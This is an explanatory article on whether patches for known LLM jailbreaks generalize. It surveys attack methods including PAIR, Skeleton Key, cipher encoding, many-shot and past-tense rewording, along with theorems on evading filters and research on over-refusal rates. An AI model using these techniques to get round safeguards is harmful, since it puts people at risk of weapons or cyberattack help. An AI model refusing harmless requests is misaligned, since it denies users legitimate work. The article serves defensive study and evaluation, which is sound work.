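# Does patching known jailbreaks generalize, or only reveal where the weaknesses are?

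## What a jailbreak fix is and how to tell whether it generalizes

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to do something its safeguards are meant to block. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the blocked behaviour is typically help with weapons, cyberattacks or other serious harm. Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because someone who has one doesn't need to find a new technique for each request.

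When a jailbreak comes to light, the developer usually responds with a targeted fix, or patch, which changes the model or its filters to block that particular jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually do this once they know about the technique. The fix's wider effects are much less clear. It might also block attacks that nobody has reported yet, or it might only push attackers to a close variant, which keeps the idea of the old attack but changes its form. The fix, or the publicity around it, might also show attackers where to look. The answer matters to AI red teamers, who attack models to find weaknesses before malicious attackers do, because they have to decide how much of what they find to publish.

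### Where the safeguards sit

A deployed model normally has several layers of protection. The innermost is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests by itself. The next is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. The system prompt is easy to change, but the model receives it as text, just like the attacker's messages, and the two can conflict.

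Safety classifiers are separate models that read inputs or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two that run in sequence. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity, and a slower one then checks whether the response is allowed. The outermost layer tracks accounts over time. Users who keep probing may face extra monitoring, lose access to some capabilities or get banned. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), accounts the company rates as higher-risk also get a model that refuses more.

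A developer can put a fix into any of these layers, so a test result means little unless it lists which layers were on. OpenAI runs its main jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the production classifiers. This isolates the model's own resistance to jailbreaks, but the score doesn't measure how well the full product resists them.

### Kinds of fix, and their usual cost

The narrowest fix is a filter that rejects any prompt containing a known string. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) built a somewhat more sophisticated version, in which a language model writes search patterns that match the observed attack and refines them until they catch few harmless prompts. Adding an instruction is a slightly broader fix. The same researchers had a model write a short text that the system appends to every user prompt to neutralize the known attack, which works only if the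 target model follows it.

Retraining a classifier can generalize further, depending on the examples. A classifier trained only on the reported prompt may learn little more than its wording. Peng and colleagues therefore generated about 1,000 imitations of each attack strategy, aimed at many different harmful requests, and trained the classifier on these together with harmless prompts, in the hope that it would learn the idea behind the attack. Adding refusal examples means training the main model on similar material, so that it refuses even when no filter is running. Adversarial training is the broadest of the usual fixes. The developer repeatedly attacks the model, often with an automated attacker, and trains it on the attacks that succeed, so the disclosed jailbreak is at most a starting point. The fixes are ordered here by how broadly each is meant to work, and experiments are needed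 to show how well each one generalizes.

The usual downside of a jailbreak fix is over-refusal, the refusal or blocking of harmless requests. A developer can easily stop a jailbreak by blocking everything that looks a bit like it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a classifier that the company retrained against one reported bypass of its Claude Fable 5 model blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless requests than before during routine coding and debugging. Some over-refusal is deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably fine, which it calls a safety margin, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless content.

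The same trade-off appears between model generations. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI reports that the system refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. Any claim that a fix works therefore needs to include the share of harmless requests allowed. Peng and colleagues controlled for extra refusals by adjusting the retrained classifier's threshold until it refused as often as the original system, so any remaining improvement could not come from simply blocking more.

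### Three results, four measurements

A fix can have three results. It can stop only the disclosed attack. It can stop the whole class of attacks based on the same idea. Or it can cause displacement, where attackers move from the blocked technique to another that still works, and their overall success falls little.

Four measurements help to tell these apart. Three are attack success rates (ASR), here the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains the blocked output. A tester can measure ASR on the disclosed attack, on variants that the developer did not use in making the fix, and under an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the defence. The fourth is how much time, skill or computing power the attack requires.

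| Result of the fix | ASR, disclosed attack | ASR, unseen variants | ASR, adaptive attacker | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops only the disclosed attack | Near zero | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | Hardly rises: some rewording |
| Stops the class | Near zero | Near zero | Clearly lower | Rises a lot |
| Displaces attackers | Near zero | Low | Almost unchanged | Rises by the price of switching, which is small if another technique is already public |

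The column for the disclosed attack has the same entry in every row. So the block rate on the reported technique, which is the figure a developer can produce most quickly after a fix, cannot distinguish between the three results. Testing variants reveals a fix that only matches the old prompt, but it cannot distinguish a fix that stopped the class from one that displaced attackers, because attackers who have moved on to a different idea no longer send variants. Only the adaptive test and the cost figure can distinguish those two results.

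Developers run all these kinds of tests. For Astra, OpenAI replayed known jailbreaks, tried systematic variations on them, and then searched automatically for new methods. The old cyber jailbreaks and their variations produced no successful exploits on the benchmark it used, but the automated search found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then mitigated. One measured part of this testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. The attackers also had an advantage over outsiders because they could see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies.

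The replay test can mislead, because attacks chosen for beating the old model will make almost any new model look better. OpenAI also reports a static test, which uses a fixed set of attacks collected in advance. In that test, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks, against 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the prompts came from automated attackers instructed to beat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI notes that the older models' low scores are expected. To check whether the gain carries over, it took half of the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training.

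### An invented example

Suppose a developer tests a newly disclosed jailbreak on 100 harmful requests (all figures here are invented). Before the fix, the jailbreak obtains the blocked output for 80 of the requests, and so do its variants. After the fix, the disclosed jailbreak works on 1 request and the variants work on 20. A skilled team is then allowed to adapt the attack to the fix. The team takes 40 hours to find an attack that works on 75 requests, whereas before the fix it took 2 hours to find one that worked on 80.

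The developer and the red team can disagree about whether a fix works and both be right, because they are using different measures. The developer can report that the technique now fails on 99 requests out of 100, that most variants fail too, and that a successful attack takes twenty times as much work. The red team can report that anyone with a free week can still get most of what they ask for.

Which column matters depends on the attacker. The 1% figure applies to a teenager who copies a prompt from a forum, and the 20% figure to someone who tries a few rewordings. An organised group with a serious purpose can easily spend 40 hours, so the relevant figure for them is 75%. In terms of the three results, this fix stopped most of a class and displaced the determined attackers, but it also had a downside.

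The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body, found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The UK government said the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, but that testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried.

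### One try or a hundred

A success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail now and succeed a minute later. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 tries has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A fix that cuts the single-try success rate to 2% therefore looks excellent in a test with one try per request, even though it gives poor protection against someone who automates repeated tries.

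The formula assumes that the tries are independent and that p stays the same throughout, but neither assumption holds exactly. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts, and one whose account gets banned after ten tries never reaches the hundredth. The value of p also differs between requests, which can change the total considerably. With 100 requests and a single-try ASR of 2%, about 87 requests will succeed within 100 tries each if every request has a 2% chance per try, but only 2 will if two requests always succeed and the other 98 never do. A test with one try per request would show an ASR of about 2% in both cases.

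Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecasting method. They model the success probabilities of different requests as draws from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. In their model, the share of requests for which all N tries fail shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is small if many requests have a success probability very close to zero. The ranking of two attacks can change with the number of tries, and the ranking of two fixes could too. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on a single try but overtook it by the fifteenth.

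In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of repetition alone by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small, older open model, without any jailbreak. None succeeded on a single try. With 100 tries each, half of the requests produced at least one answer that an AI judge counted as harmful. A cruder judge, which only checked that stock refusal phrases were absent, counted all 50 as successes. The true figure may well be lower than half, because some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, and 100 tries give the judge more chances to count a harmless answer as harmful. The two judges differed much more on attacks that used translation into less common languages, where the average attack success rate was 96.0% with the phrase-matching judge and 2.7% with the AI judge.

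A comparison of a model before and after a fix needs to use the same requests, the same number of tries and the same judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published comparisons often don't do this. One study they examined gave its own attack 392 responses per request and a rival attack one. With 392 tries, an attack that has a 1% chance of success per try succeeds at least once about 98% of the time. Using the same judge can still mislead, because it may make different errors on different models. In a worked example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time, but a judge that is right 80% of the time on each measures failure rates of 60% and 46%. A fix that changes how a model phrases its answers could shift the measured ASR in the same way, with no change in safety.

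### What attackers learn

The second half of the question is whether attackers learn anything new from a fix or its disclosure. In ordinary software, attackers can find the flaw a patch closes by comparing the program before and after (patch diffing). With jailbreaks, the most obvious leak is the description of the technique itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that posting a powerful jailbreak openly lets bad actors use it on every affected model until someone patches it. Details about the defence can also leak, and OpenAI's public account of Astra's safeguards omits information that attackers might find useful.

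Whether a fix generalizes is a separate question from whether it reveals a weakness. A fix may stop an entire class of attacks on one company's model while the published technique still works against a competitor that has not patched. Another fix may generalize badly but reveal nothing, because the trick was already common knowledge. The draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that Anthropic published in 2026 makes a similar distinction, with separate scores for how many tasks a technique works on, how much effort it takes to use once the attacker has it, and how easily an attacker can get it. In the invented example, finding the new attack takes 40 hours. If the team posts it, the next person needs only a few minutes to copy the prompt, even though the model's ASR has not changed.

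## Reasons from theory and model internals to expect a fix to carry over, or not

A fix for one jailbreak also stops others that share the cause it removes, but does nothing about those that use a different gap. Theoretical work on safety training and filters mostly suggests that jailbreaks use separate gaps, while some studies of what happens inside a model during a jailbreak have found something that different jailbreaks share.

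### Why safety training fails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes of jailbreaks that later papers still use. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A prompt can make these goals conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying an otherwise ordinary instruction. Wei and colleagues tested this with instructions that made refusal awkward. GPT-4 complied with 25% of 32 harmful requests under this attack, and with none when the researchers reversed the instructions.

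Mismatched generalization, the other cause, occurs when safety training doesn't cover everything a model can do. Models learn their general abilities from a much wider range of text than safety training uses, so a model may be able to read a request in an unusual encoding without having learned to refuse requests in that form. More capable models can be more vulnerable. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read one of the encodings tested, so the attack failed, but GPT-4 could read it and complied with about a third of the requests.

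Either cause would keep a narrow fix from generalizing far. Training a model to refuse one framing doesn't remove the conflict between obeying and refusing, so an attacker can look for another framing that exploits it. Training it to refuse in one encoding extends its safety training a little, but the refusals may not carry over to other encodings. Wei and colleagues also argue that scaling alone won't solve either problem, because the conflict lies in the training objective and larger models keep gaining abilities that safety training has to cover.

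The closest that Wei and colleagues' data comes to testing a fix is Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. Role-play attacks that worked on up to 75% of requests against GPT-4 failed almost entirely against Claude. (Wei and colleagues put their success rate at zero, though their results list one attack at 9%.) So the training seems to have covered role play as a class. But Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play prompts, which suggests that it had partly learned to refuse role play itself rather than harmful requests. Other attacks still worked on as many as 84% of the requests, and for every request, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded. This looks a lot like displacement, although the researchers had no version of the model without the role-play training for comparison.

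Newer models show the same unevenness. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports tests of 30 attacks on ten models. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the average ASR was 9.13%, and half of the attacks never worked. Yet one attack succeeded 82% of the time and another 51.1%. If OpenAI fixed both completely and nothing else changed, the average would fall to about 4.7%, but three of the remaining attacks would still succeed at least 20% of the time. The lower average would not matter to an attacker who could choose one of those three.

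The strongest attacks in Wei and colleagues' tests combined several simple techniques, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of techniques. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on this finding with the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together, because the combination lies outside what safety training covered. If that is right, a developer who has fixed two jailbreaks separately still needs to test them together.

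### What the theorems on filtering prove

Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter can't flag an encoded request that it can't decode. Two groups have tried to prove that this kind of worry is justified.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, start from Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A filter therefore can't correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and text length. Antivirus software is useful despite the same difficulty.

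Their second theorem does cover texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its output when the user asks, and that the filter receives only the output, with no information about which transformations the user can undo. It also requires the filter to treat a disguised harmful text as harmful if the reader can remove the disguise. Under these assumptions, the filter must permit either everything or nothing. Suppose it permits text A and forbids text B. Some reversible transformation turns B into A, so the filter can't distinguish A from a disguised B and must forbid A as well. The same argument applies to every other permitted text.

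The proof allows any transformation, including one that the user could write down only if they already had the forbidden text. A real attacker needs a general-purpose disguise, such as encryption, and a model that applies it without mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the strict result fails if the filter can see the prompt as well as the output, and they didn't consider methods that read the model's internals. They also point out that a user can request harmless-looking pieces in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards, though this only works for someone who knows how the pieces fit together. They advise treating the matter as a computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users, or with a fixed set of approved inputs and outputs where the risk justifies such a restricted model.

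Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a result about filters on prompts. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. A standard one asks for

r^(2^t) mod n, where n = p × q

and p and q are large secret primes. Whoever created the puzzle knows p and q and can use them to shorten the calculation drastically. Everyone else, as far as anyone knows, has to square a number t times in a row, and extra computers don't help.

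If time-lock puzzles exist, the theorem shows that for any source of sufficiently varied harmless prompts, there is a source of harmful prompts, and a model that obeys them, such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The proof encrypts the harmful request with the solution to a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't, then hides the result in the random choices that produce an innocent-looking text. A related theorem about output filters holds even for filters with more computing power than the model, in a setting where neither can check directly whether an output is harmful.

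However, the proof uses a model built to look for such puzzles and obey what it finds. Ball, Gluch and colleagues acknowledge that this model is contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have sometimes led to real attacks. They also assume that the model is untrusted and that someone is trying to control it from outside. A company fixing its own model is in a better position because it can retrain the model and inspect its internals, and the theorem doesn't rule out safeguards that do this.

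These theorems are a good reason to distrust any promise that an outside filter will stop every attack. They are of little use for judging ordinary fixes, because proving that some attack must exist doesn't establish how hard it is to find, or how likely a fix for one jailbreak is to stop another.

### A direction that different jailbreaks share

The reasons to expect a fix to carry over come from the models' internals. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. A direction is a pattern of change in these activations, and researchers can move a model along it by adding or subtracting the pattern. For example, the average difference between a model's activations on many harmful requests and many harmless ones is a direction that roughly represents harmfulness.

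Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, did this for jailbreaks. (Ball and Kreuter also co-wrote the paper on the time-lock theorem.) They ran 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests on seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each type that worked well enough, they averaged the difference in activations between 282 requests with the jailbreak and the same requests without it, which gave one direction, or vector, per type. They then subtracted a vector from the middle-layer activations of jailbreak prompts that had succeeded, and checked whether the jailbreaks still worked. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same size.

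| Model | Successful jailbreaks tested | ASR after subtracting a jailbreak vector (average) | ASR after subtracting a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 260 | 2.3% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 260 | 2.4% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 240 | 0.1% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 280 | 4.5% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 37 | 0.0% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37 | 2.5% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50 | 14.1% | 57.2% |

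The ASR here is the share of previously successful jailbreaks that still worked, so it starts at 100%. The averages include tests of a vector on its own type of jailbreak, but most of the tests on the first four models were on other types. Even the least effective vector left only 17.8% of the jailbreaks working. A vector from a suffix that looks like gibberish also stopped jailbreaks written in normal sentences, which suggests that the two types have something in common.

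Much of what the jailbreaks have in common seems to be that they make the request register as less harmful. Removing the harmfulness component from the vectors raised the share of jailbreaks that survived from 2.3% to 48.0% in Vicuna 13B, but only from 4.5% to 6.6% in MPT 7B, so something else must explain the vectors' effect in MPT 7B. The jailbreak types that most reduced perceived harmfulness also weren't the most successful.

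This may not be evidence for a general fix, because subtracting a jailbreak vector may simply push the model towards refusing. Most of the vectors point roughly away from the harmfulness direction, so subtracting one partly adds that direction, which made models refuse even harmless questions. A model that refused everything would also score 0% in the table. The researchers checked for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, which doesn't show how often the altered model refuses harmless requests. Even so, Qwen, which had the near-perfect result, lost 16 percentage points on the exam, while the other models lost at most 5.

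The study excluded multi-turn attacks and the two text encodings from Wei and colleagues' collection. Those encodings are the clearest examples of mismatched generalization, so the shared direction comes mostly from jailbreaks that the model can read without decoding.

### Sharing between models is a different matter

A jailbreak can also work on several models because the models resemble each other. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) studied this with 20 open models and 10,329 prompts, made by applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. It measured how similar two models are by checking whether both place the same harmless prompts close together in their activations. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one tended to predict its success on the other. The prediction was never poor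 for highly similar pairs, although it also worked well for some dissimilar pairs.

Training some models to imitate the harmless answers of others made the models more alike, and jailbreaks then carried over between them more often. This suggests that similarity is at least part of why jailbreaks carry over, although the training could have changed other things too.

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not just missing safety training. A fix inside one model therefore leaves similar models with the same weakness until their own developers act. Their finding doesn't show that different kinds of jailbreak have a common cause, so it gives no direct reason to expect that fixing one kind will stop another. Angell and colleagues recommend classifiers outside the model, which a developer can update separately. This doesn't contradict what Ball,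 Gluch and colleagues argue, because an outside classifier can stop many attacks without offering any guarantee.

### Detectors that fail on new attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached a much less hopeful result. They ran 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods on five open models. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from a model's activations whether an attempt would succeed. On attack methods in their training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two.

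To test the probes on new attacks, the researchers took the ten most successful methods and left each one out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the missing method ranged from 41% to 79% across models and probe types, compared with 50% for guessing. The best results came from Ministral 8B, which had little safety training. For Qwen2.5 7B, no type of probe averaged more than 51%. A probe that scores below 50% is systematically wrong about the new attack, perhaps because a feature that went with success in the known attacks goes with failure in this one, or because the cut-off between success and failure has moved.

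Probes meant to detect harmful prompts in general have a similar problem. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that their accuracy exceeded 98% on data like their training data but fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other data. The paper attributes the drop to the probes having learned superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. A detector trained on reported jailbreaks could easily learn superficial patterns too.

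Kirch and colleagues take their result as evidence that different jailbreaks exploit different features. They add that universal features may still exist in a form their probes couldn't detect.

### Do these results conflict?

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery changed the model's activations and checked whether it refused. Kirch and colleagues tested whether a pattern learned from old attacks could distinguish successful from failed attempts at a new one. Jailbreaks could well look different as inputs and still all depend on the model not refusing. In that case, pushing the model towards refusal would stop most of them, while a detector trained on some of them would miss the rest.

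Kirch and colleagues' data fit this reading to some extent. They also used their probes to steer the models' activations, and the best version cut compliance with 100 plainly worded harmful requests from 21.0% to 4.8%, averaged over the five models. Probes that detect new attacks poorly can therefore still be useful for steering. But these requests contained no jailbreaks, so the experiment doesn't show that the steering carries over from one jailbreak to another.

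The choice of models may also explain some of the difference. The two studies' results look more alike on Llama 3.2 3B, the only model that appears in both. The jailbreak vectors worked least well on that model, and the probes averaged between 55% and 64% on new attacks.

In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) looked for the cause of each successful jailbreak separately. Using the 10,800 attempts from Kirch and colleagues' study, they compared the activations on a jailbreak prompt with those on the same request without the jailbreak. Their method copies over one small piece of the difference at a time, always the piece with the largest estimated effect, until the model starts to refuse. In a Llama model, this took about six changes on average, while earlier methods often failed to produce a refusal with 20.

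In early layers, the changes mostly affected the words of the request, while in later layers they shifted towards punctuation and the markers just before the model's answer. This would make sense if different jailbreaks start in different places and meet later, at the decision to refuse. In one case that the researchers examined closely, it was enough to strengthen a feature linked to harmful requests and weaken one linked to harmless questions about code. Kumar and Ahuja expect other jailbreaks to depend on other features. They also cite an earlier study in which the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks, which is evidence against the idea that every jailbreak works by hiding the harm.

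The method isn't a defence yet, because it needs the plain version of the request, which a deployed system doesn't have. It also measures refusal mainly by the first piece of the answer, and the paper describes interpreting the early layers as slow and error-prone.

How well a targeted fix generalises depends largely on which part of this process it changes. Most of the quick fixes, such as a search pattern or a retrained classifier, have to recognise the attack, so the probe results are more relevant to them, and those results suggest that the fixes won't generalise far. A fix that strengthens refusal itself might generalise further, but with more over-refusal. Even that wider generalisation isn't certain, since *Steering Beyond the Support* reports that existing steering defences, which researchers fit to a limited set of known jailbreaks, fail on unseen ones. The paper proposes simulating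 the activations of a jailbroken model without using any examples of attacks.

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) look for a common element in the attacks rather than in the model. They argue that most new jailbreaks recombine a limited set of older tactics. If so, a developer could defend a model against attacks nobody has written yet by training it on many combinations of those tactics. The paper reports that this kind of training generalizes strongly to unseen jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues' training on imitated attacks relies on a more modest version of the same idea.

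## Experiments that fix known attacks and test on variants

In their Rapid Response experiment, Peng and colleagues directly test their imitation training by doing what a developer does after a jailbreak is discovered. They take a successful example, build a fix from it, and check which attacks still work.

### One example of each attack

The researchers used six attack strategies. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target answers it. ReNeLLM hides the request in another task, such as completing a computer program. In Skeleton Key, the attacker asks the model to add warnings to harmful answers instead of refusing. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples of an assistant that always complies. Crescendo works up to the request over a conversation, and Cipher writes it in a secret code. The targets were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B,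 and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, checked prompts before they reached each one.

For each strategy, the researchers also prepared a variant that they did not use in the fix. For example, the Cipher variant used a different code, and the PAIR variant added misspellings and stray characters. Each test set had its own 100 harmful requests, none of which appeared in the training set. Every test therefore measured whether a fix carried over to new requests, and the variant tests also measured whether it carried over to a new form of the attack.

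Three of the five defences were the search patterns, protective text and retrained classifier described earlier. The fourth trained a simple classifier on lists of numbers that roughly represent each prompt's meaning. The fifth left Llama Guard unchanged but added to its input the five known jailbreaks most similar to the prompt being checked.

The retrained classifier did best. With one observed example of each strategy, it cut the ASR by an average of 99.6% on the same strategies and 93.6% on the variants. Peng and colleagues also describe these results as reductions by factors of more than 240 and more than 15. The two sets of figures are related by

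reduction factor = 1 / (1 − cut)

A 99.6% cut leaves 0.4% of the original ASR, a 250-fold reduction (the difference from 240 is due to rounding). The 93.6% cut on the variants leaves 6.4%, a reduction of about 15.6 times. The percentages make the two results look closer than they are, because the ASR remaining on the variants, as a share of its starting value, is about 16 times as large.

The search patterns also cut the ASR more than 15-fold on the same strategies, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants. This is probably because the patterns match characters, and several variants kept the idea of the attack but changed the characters. For example, a pattern written for one secret code won't match a different one. The protective text sometimes did better on the variants than on the original attacks, perhaps because it is addressed to the target model and doesn't have to recognize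 the attack.

Most of the retrained classifier's success depended on the imitations. When the researchers trained it on the single observed example repeated many times, the average ASR across both test sets was 12%. With 1,000 attempted imitations per strategy, the ASR fell to about 1.3%, even though the model that wrote them often failed to copy the technique. For the search patterns, the same increase only about halved the ASR.

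These are good results, but the variants were fairly mild. Peng and colleagues chose them in advance, so none was a response to the fix, and the many-shot variant only used more examples. They also trained the classifier on all six strategies, so the experiment can't show whether training on five would have helped against the sixth. The harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection of user chats, which the researchers acknowledge probably helped keep the classifier's refusal rate low.

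### A change of tense

Models that had held up well against older attacks were vulnerable to a much simpler variant. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, rewrote 100 harmful requests as questions about how people had done these things in the past. They tried up to 20 rewordings of each request. The attack success rate against GPT-4o, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 1% for direct requests to 88%. A single rewording was enough for 57% of the requests.

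They also tried an older attack, which adds an optimized string of characters to the request. A comparison of the two attacks on an older and a newer OpenAI model, both scored by the same Llama 3 judge, looks like this:

| Attack | ASR on GPT-3.5 Turbo | ASR on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Older optimized strings | 47% | 1% |
| Past tense, up to 20 tries | 47% | 65% |

By this judge, the two attacks worked equally well against GPT-3.5 Turbo, but against the newer GPT-4o the old attack had nearly stopped working while the past-tense attack worked better than before. Andriushchenko and Flammarion take this as a sign that newer models can patch known attacks and stay vulnerable to new ones. That is plausible, but the old attack's strings were optimized on a different model, Vicuna, and the attack may have failed because GPT-4o may resemble Vicuna less than GPT-3.5 Turbo does.

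R2D2 is a clearer case because its developers had adversarially trained it against this kind of optimized string. The past-tense attack still succeeded on 98% of requests, though R2D2 was already weak, complying with 23% of the direct requests.

The researchers then tried to fix the problem in GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the harmful requests. They included ordinary conversations in the training data to limit over-refusal, and tested the trained model on the other 50 requests.

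| Refusal examples in the training mix | ASR with past tense | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The over-refusal figures are for borderline but harmless requests on the same topics. The lightest fix cut the attack's success rate by about two thirds and increased over-refusal only slightly. A slightly heavier fix stopped the attack completely but made the model refuse more than a fifth of the harmless requests. Adding more refusal examples only made over-refusal worse.

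The test requests were new, but they had the same form as the training examples. A 0% ASR therefore shows that the model had learned to refuse past-tense requests in general, but not that it had got better at refusing other rewordings. Future-tense rewordings would have been an obvious check, because they had worked for 25% of requests against the original GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the fine-tuning results cover only the present and past tense.

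### Raising the price of an attack

Many-shot jailbreaking allows a more exact test, because the attacker can make it stronger by adding examples. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that the attack on Claude 2.0 never worked with five examples but worked consistently with 256. They measured its strength by how unlikely the model finds a harmful answer. With n examples in the prompt, this follows a power law:

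−log P(harmful answer) = C × n^(−α) + K

A lower value means that the harmful answer is more likely. C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly extra examples wear down the model's resistance, and K is a constant that can be ignored here. If the attack starts to work when the value falls to some level L, the number of examples it needs is

n = (C / L)^(1/α)

A fix can therefore help by raising C, so that the attacker needs more examples, or by bringing α close to zero, which is much better because adding examples then hardly helps.

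Anil and colleagues trained models to respond harmlessly to many-shot attacks with up to ten examples, then tested them on attacks with up to 30. Training raised C, the starting difficulty of the attack, but hardly changed α, the rate at which adding examples makes the attack more effective. The same happened with reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for its better answers. As an illustration, if α were 0.5, doubling C would mean that an attacker needed four times as many examples, but the attack would still work if they all fit in the prompt.

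This may be good enough in a product that accepts only short prompts. But Anil and colleagues found that adding another jailbreak to the examples reduces the number needed, which could undo some of the gain. They also changed the format of the examples, as an attacker might to avoid a filter. This shifted C but had little effect on α, so an attacker who had to change the format could still succeed with a long enough prompt.

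A fix that needs far fewer resources did better in one test. Putting warning text before and after the prompt cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2% for an attack with 205 examples. The researchers left measuring its effect on harmless requests for later work.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a more encouraging result from fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot attacks and ordinary conversations. On two sets of harmful questions left out of training, adding examples to the attack no longer made harmful answers more likely. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests than the original.

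The two results may be compatible, because Ackerman and Panickssery trained on much longer attacks. Their training attacks had up to 49 examples for harmful questions and up to 65 for insults, and their tests stopped at 48. Anil and colleagues tested attacks three times as long as those in training. The later study therefore shows that a fix can hold for attack lengths within its training range, but not whether it holds for longer ones. On one set of questions, more examples still helped the attack a little after fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the attack would start working again at around 256 examples, which would need a prompt about four times as long as their setup allowed.

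### Removing the answer instead of recognizing the attack

All of these fixes except the warning texts train the model on examples of the attack. Another approach is to make the model worse at producing the harmful answer, whatever the prompt looks like. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From Theft to Bomb-Making* using unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing particular content.

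They took 100 harmful questions, with a harmful answer and a refusal for each, and used no jailbreaks in training. They then attacked the models with questions on which they hadn't trained. The table has some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training method | ASR, handwritten jailbreaks | ASR, PAIR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.8% | 80% | 4.0% |
| Refusal examples only | 54.3% | 69% | 4.4% |
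| Circuit Breaker | 3.9% | 7% | 5.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0.8% | 15% | 29.6% |

Refusal training helped only a little, but Safe Unlearning and Circuit Breaker nearly stopped the handwritten jailbreaks. Safe Unlearning makes the harmful answers less likely and also trains on refusals. Circuit Breaker changes the model's activations on harmful answers so that they no longer resemble the original ones. The protection spread to untrained questions, which Zhang and colleagues call a ripple effect. For example, a model that unlearns how to steal may also stop explaining how to build a bomb.

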